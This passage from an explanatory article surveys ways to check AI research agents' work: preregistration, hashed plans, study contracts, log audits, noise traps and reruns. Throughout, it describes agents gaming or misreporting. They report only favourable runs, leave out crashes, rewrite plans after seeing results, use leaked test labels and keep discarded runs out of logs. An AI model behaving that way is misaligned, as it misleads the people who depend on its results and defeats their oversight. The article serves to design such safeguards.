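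The evidence that registration works comes from human research. According to the review in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026), 97% of the psychology studies in one large replication project originally reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did. Preregistered studies tend to report smaller effects and more null results, as we would expect if registering a plan reduces selective reporting. However, researchers who register their plans may also be more careful in other ways.

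Vaccaro studies AI agents as experimental subjects, not as researchers, but her reasons for registering studies in advance apply to both. Recruiting people takes time and money, which limits how many versions of a study a researcher can try. Conventional machine-learning tests are easy to repeat, but they usually fix the data and the score. Experiments on AI agents are also easy to repeat, and the researcher can change the data and the score. Vaccaro measured how far an irrelevant number shifts a language model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of model, wording, questions and analysis. The results ranged from a strong shift towards the number to a strong shift away from it, so a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion by reporting only a few of them.

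Low costs may also strengthen the case for requiring a plan. *Publication Design with Incentives in Mind* (2025), a theoretical study of scientific publishing, compares a planned experiment with an observational study that the researcher can manipulate. The experiment is preferable if the observational study is cheap enough.

### Proving when the agent wrote the plan

A company needs to know that the plan it sees at the end is the one the agent wrote at the start. In *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (September 2026), Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues proposed hashing agents' research plans and recording the hashes in a shared register. A hash is a short code computed from a file. Changing even one character of the file produces a different code, and nobody can work out the file from the code, so an agent can prove when it wrote a plan without revealing it.

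The Google DeepMind researchers mainly want to establish who had an idea first and to avoid duplicated work. They propose that an agent hash its prompt, working context and experimental design before anyone evaluates the idea. Institutions would also register hashes of the settings of every experiment they run, so an agent planning the same experiment would find a match and could pay to see the details.

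Recording a hash of the plan in advance would stop an agent from quietly rewriting the plan after seeing the results. A complete register of experiments would also make it harder to hide failed runs. But a hash proves only that a plan existed on a certain date. An agent could register 20 plans, one for each group of viewers, and later reveal only the one that passed. A useless method would then pass 64% of the time, the same rate as when the agent searched the groups without a plan.

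The company therefore has to see how many plans the agent registered, including the ones it never opened. That requires a reliable identity for the agent, which Tomašev and colleagues describe as an open problem because agents can copy themselves and create sub-agents. Finding duplicates also requires everyone to describe experiments in standard terms, since the same experiment described in different words has a different hash. And a register can't detect a false measurement that someone typed in, so the researchers also want laboratory instruments to sign their own data. They haven't tested any of these proposals.

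### Study contracts

A registered plan doesn't show whether the agent followed it. Waks and Glocker (2026), in *What Output-Only Review Cannot Verify*, propose a study contract, which software compares with a record of what the agent actually ran. The contract fixes:

- the question, and how far the conclusion may reach
- the data
- the methods to compare
- the metrics and the rules for deciding between the methods
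- the list of runs the study should contain
- the evidence that each claim needs
- who has approved the study
- which changes the agent may make along the way

The agent can read the contract and propose changes to it, but only a person whose identity the system has verified can approve them.

Listing the runs in advance prevents the agent from choosing which failures to count. If the contract lists 24 runs and 20 finish, the record has to account for all 24, and a retry counts as another attempt at the same run. Suppose the new method beats the old one in 15 of the 20 completed runs, and the four missing runs crashed because the new method is unstable. Its win rate is 75% if the agent leaves out the crashes and 62.5% if they count as losses. A reviewer who reads only the 20 results may find nothing wrong with them. The contract therefore states in advance how to treat missing runs, so the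 agent can't decide after seeing which figure looks better.

Waks and Glocker also give a logical argument for why such a reviewer can't catch everything. A set of files might contain no test on outside data, which would violate a contract that requires the test but not one that makes it optional. The files are identical in both cases, so a reviewer who sees only the files can't tell the cases apart. A more capable reviewer would have the same problem, because the missing fact is in the contract.

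They illustrated this with eight pairs of study packages they had written themselves. Each pair had a sound version and one with a planted fault. Eighteen language models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic reviewed each package separately, without the contract. The table shows how many models noticed each fault.

| Planted fault | Models that flagged it, out of 18 |
| --- | --- |
| The configuration differs from the approved one | 18 |
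| The compared methods had unequal budgets or stopping rules | 17 |
| The claim reaches beyond the evidence | 17 |
| The list of files needed to rebuild the study is incomplete | 17 |
| The agent ran a different workload from the approved one | 16 |
| A file doesn't match its recorded hash | 16 |
| The package doesn't state how the data were split | 2 |
| A required results file is missing | 1 |

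The models found most faults that left a contradiction in the package, but almost none where something was missing. They never classified a faulty package as sound. In the 40 cases where they missed a fault, they abstained 32 times and returned no usable answer eight times. They also abstained on 63 of the 144 reviews of sound packages.

The prompt may explain some of this. It listed both kinds of absence as possible faults, but it also told the models that missing evidence doesn't prove a defect and that they should abstain if they couldn't decide.

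A simple program given the contract caught all eight faults and raised no false alarms. This is weak evidence for the program, because it also had a rule written for the particular fault in each pair. Waks and Glocker acknowledge that they haven't compared it with language models given the same information. Their preprint has not been peer reviewed.

A contract has other drawbacks. Before the study begins, someone has to know which tests it needs, and a person has to approve every significant change. The records must also reach the checking software by a route the agent can't alter. Even then, the software can confirm only that the study followed the contract. Waks and Glocker warn that an agent scored on compliance could propose narrow studies that are easy to complete and hardly worth doing.

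### Auditing the logs

A company that hasn't fixed the agent's choices in advance can try to reconstruct them from the agent's logs and code. Luo and colleagues measured how much these records help in detecting faults, using projects from the two AI scientist systems they had studied. For each of four kinds of fault, they assembled 200 cases, half with the fault and half without. They used a May 2025 version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the auditor, and gave it instructions for recognising the fault along with either the finished paper alone or the paper with the logs and code.

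| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misleading metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Choosing results by their test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so the paper alone was almost useless to the auditor. The records also raised the auditor's F1 score from 0.48 to 0.75. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults the auditor catches with the share of its alarms that are correct.

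The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, because most projects may not have a given fault. Suppose one project in ten does. With the logs and code, the auditor catches 78% of the faulty projects but also flags 30% of the sound ones, so only about 22% of its alarms are correct. If its errors on the four checks were independent, about 77% of projects with none of the faults would set off at least one alarm. A company can use an audit like this to decide which projects to check first, but someone still has to confirm whether the faults are real.

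Real faults may also be harder to find than those in the experiment, some of which Luo and colleagues added by hand because they were rare or absent in the systems' own work. They changed the code and logs to match. They caution that the method may miss misconduct that leaves no trace in the logs. Newer auditors may be more accurate, but no auditor can find a discarded run that the agent kept out of the record. The company should therefore have the computing system, not the agent, write the log.

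### Noise as a trap

Echenique and He propose a check on analysts who already have the data. Before releasing a dataset, its owner adds random errors to it and keeps an original copy. An analyst who searches the released copy for any pattern that fits will often find one created by the errors, and the owner can expose this false pattern by testing it on the original. The US Census Bureau already adds random errors to protect people's privacy.

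In their model, the dataset contains N cases and an unlimited number of yes-or-no features, one of which always matches the outcome. An informed analyst has narrowed the explanation to two features, one that always matches and one that never does. An uninformed analyst doesn't know where to look and picks any feature that matches the outcome in every case. The owner flips each feature's entries with probability q before releasing the data. She then accepts a proposed feature only if it matches the outcome in every case in the original data.

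Each match that the uninformed analyst found has a probability q of being an error, so his proposal passes with probability

(1 - q)^N

The informed analyst is much harder to mislead. He only has to decide between two features, and he would pick the wrong one only if most of the evidence about them were wrong.

The table shows the model's results for ten cases. The owner gains 1 when she accepts the true explanation and loses 1 when she accepts a false one. Half of the analysts are informed.

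| Share of entries flipped | Informed analyst passes | Uninformed analyst passes | Owner's average payoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 35% | 0.33 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 11% | 0.45 |
| 30% | 97% | 3% | 0.47 |
| 40% | 81% | 0.6% | 0.40 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.25 |

A moderate amount of noise removes most of the false explanations while hindering the informed analyst only a little, but too much makes the data useless to everyone. Holding out some cases for a final test would serve a similar purpose. Echenique and He suggest adding noise when data are hard to split, such as records of people who influence one another. Luo and colleagues drew on this idea when they mislabelled examples to check whether their systems had accessed the test labels.

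The trap works against an analyst who will accept any pattern, and a company may have hired its research agent to do that kind of open search. It is less suited to an agent that favours one answer and looks only for evidence that supports it. The model also allows only one proposal. At 30% noise, an uninformed agent that could keep submitting would pass after about 35 attempts on average, so the owner has to limit the number of tries.

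### Changing course without losing the evidence

A fixed plan also prevents useful changes. The agents in Arcadia's most successful run replaced an exhausted metric with harder tests of their own, which a strict plan would have ruled out. Kirgis and colleagues' agents needed to abandon a weak line of work, and a plan that held them to it would have made things worse.

Human researchers face the same problem. *"Post" Pre-Analysis Plans* (Sarfati and Vilfort, 2025) gives the example of a study of sleep among poor city dwellers. The study's plan named net savings as the main measure of saving, but participants withdrew large sums just before the study ended, so the researchers judged deposits to be a better measure. In a survey the paper cites, 83% of experimental economists accepted departures from a plan if the researchers disclosed them, but they disagreed widely about how large the departures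 could be.

Disclosing a change to the plan doesn't by itself make the new result as strong as a planned one. Sarfati and Vilfort ask researchers to state which results would have led them to make the change, and then correct the statistics for that condition. Suppose an agent adds an unplanned analysis to its report only if the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors above zero. The table shows how often a useless method would produce an estimate at least as high, before and after the correction.

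| Estimate, in standard errors | Uncorrected | Among results the agent would report |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.1 | 1.8% | 71% |
| 3 | 0.13% | 5.4% |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% |

An estimate just above the threshold provides almost no evidence, while one far above it is still convincing. The correction is necessary even if the researcher only wants the truth, because a chance result can lead an honest researcher to change the plan as easily as a dishonest one. Kasy and Spiess's plans, by contrast, are useful only when there is a conflict of interest. Sarfati and Vilfort's argument may matter more for research agents, because agents' mistakes are often unintentional.

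The correction depends on the agent giving its real reason for the change, which it could misstate or not know. Sarfati and Vilfort show that the method still works, with less precision, if researchers can describe only some of the results that would have led to the change. They also suggest that journals agree on standard cut-offs, so the correction depends less on what each researcher says.

A change of plan needs no correction if the reason for it has nothing to do with the data or comes from a separate sample. The streaming company could therefore let the agent change its plan at any time, as long as the agent records the date, the reason and the new test, and then runs that test on viewers it hasn't studied before.

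For example, when the agent searched 20 groups of viewers for one that passed a 5% test, its report should have raised the company's estimate that the method is good from 30% to only 40%. If the method then passes the same test on new viewers from the reported group, the estimate should rise to 91%. Although the agent was free to search, only about 3% of useless methods would pass both stages. This works only if the company counts every attempt at confirmation, since an agent that could secretly repeat the second stage would soon pass it by chance.

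The main drawback is that confirmation requires fresh data. If the company has a fixed number of viewers and saves half of them for confirmation, a test that would detect a good method 80% of the time with all the viewers will detect it only 55% of the time with half of them. Where the agent can generate new data by running more simulations, this mostly takes computing time.

Waks and Glocker include a similar arrangement in their contracts, which fix the rules for changing the plan rather than every step. For example, a contract can state what the agent may search, when it may stop and how it may add runs. An agent that goes beyond those rules must either get a new approval or label the work exploratory and make a weaker claim. Their software so far enforces only part of this, mainly the rules for starting and retrying runs.

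### What a rerun can reveal

The easiest way to rerun an experiment is to run the agent's final code again on the same data. This can expose an invented number or a missing file, but not selective reporting. If the agent tested 20 groups and reported only the most favourable result, rerunning the code for that group will reproduce that result.

Rerunning an agent with the same instructions shows how much its result depends on luck. Luo and colleagues ran each of their systems five times on the version of their task where 20% of the validation and test labels were wrong and the training labels were correct. Agent Laboratory reported test accuracies of 50%, 59%, 71%, 74% and 80%. Someone who saw only one run could have concluded that the task was hopeless, since guessing would give 50%, or that the agent had almost reached the limit of about 80% set by the wrong labels.

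The AI Scientist v2 scored between 77% and 80% in three of its five runs and 100% in the other two, where it hadn't used the data as provided. Even a company that didn't know about the wrong labels might have noticed the gap and asked why those two runs differed.

Agreement between runs is less informative, because a habit shared by every run also makes them agree, as with the near-identical methods in ResearchGym. Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI scientists built on similar models will follow the same research paths and repeat the same dead ends. Rerunning the work with a different model is therefore a better check, though two models may still share a habit.

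To learn why an agent made a choice, the company has to change something between runs. Luo and colleagues reversed the test scores to see whether their systems were using them, and Gunsilius and colleagues gave fresh copies of an agent different samples of the data. Rerunning the agents unchanged would have shown only that they usually made the same choice.

Reproducing the starting point can be difficult. Vaccaro warns that a provider may change a model without changing its name, so a company should record the exact version, the settings and the full prompt. If the original agent relied on private memory or an earlier conversation, the company needs those too. Someone can also keep rerunning an agent until it gives the expected answer, so the company should decide on the number of reruns in advance and report all of them.

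Repeating a whole project can be expensive, but a company can often repeat just the decision it is worried about. Luo and colleagues ran Agent Laboratory's benchmark selection 1,000 times. This was practical because they had found that the choice never changed later, so they could stop each run as soon as the system had prepared its data.

Tomašev and colleagues propose paying independent laboratories to repeat important findings. Part of the original agent's income would stay locked until another laboratory had reproduced its result. The auditors wouldn't know whose work they were checking or what other auditors had found, which would make collusion harder. A failed replication alone wouldn't prove the original result wrong, since contamination or faulty equipment can also keep a true result from being reproduced.
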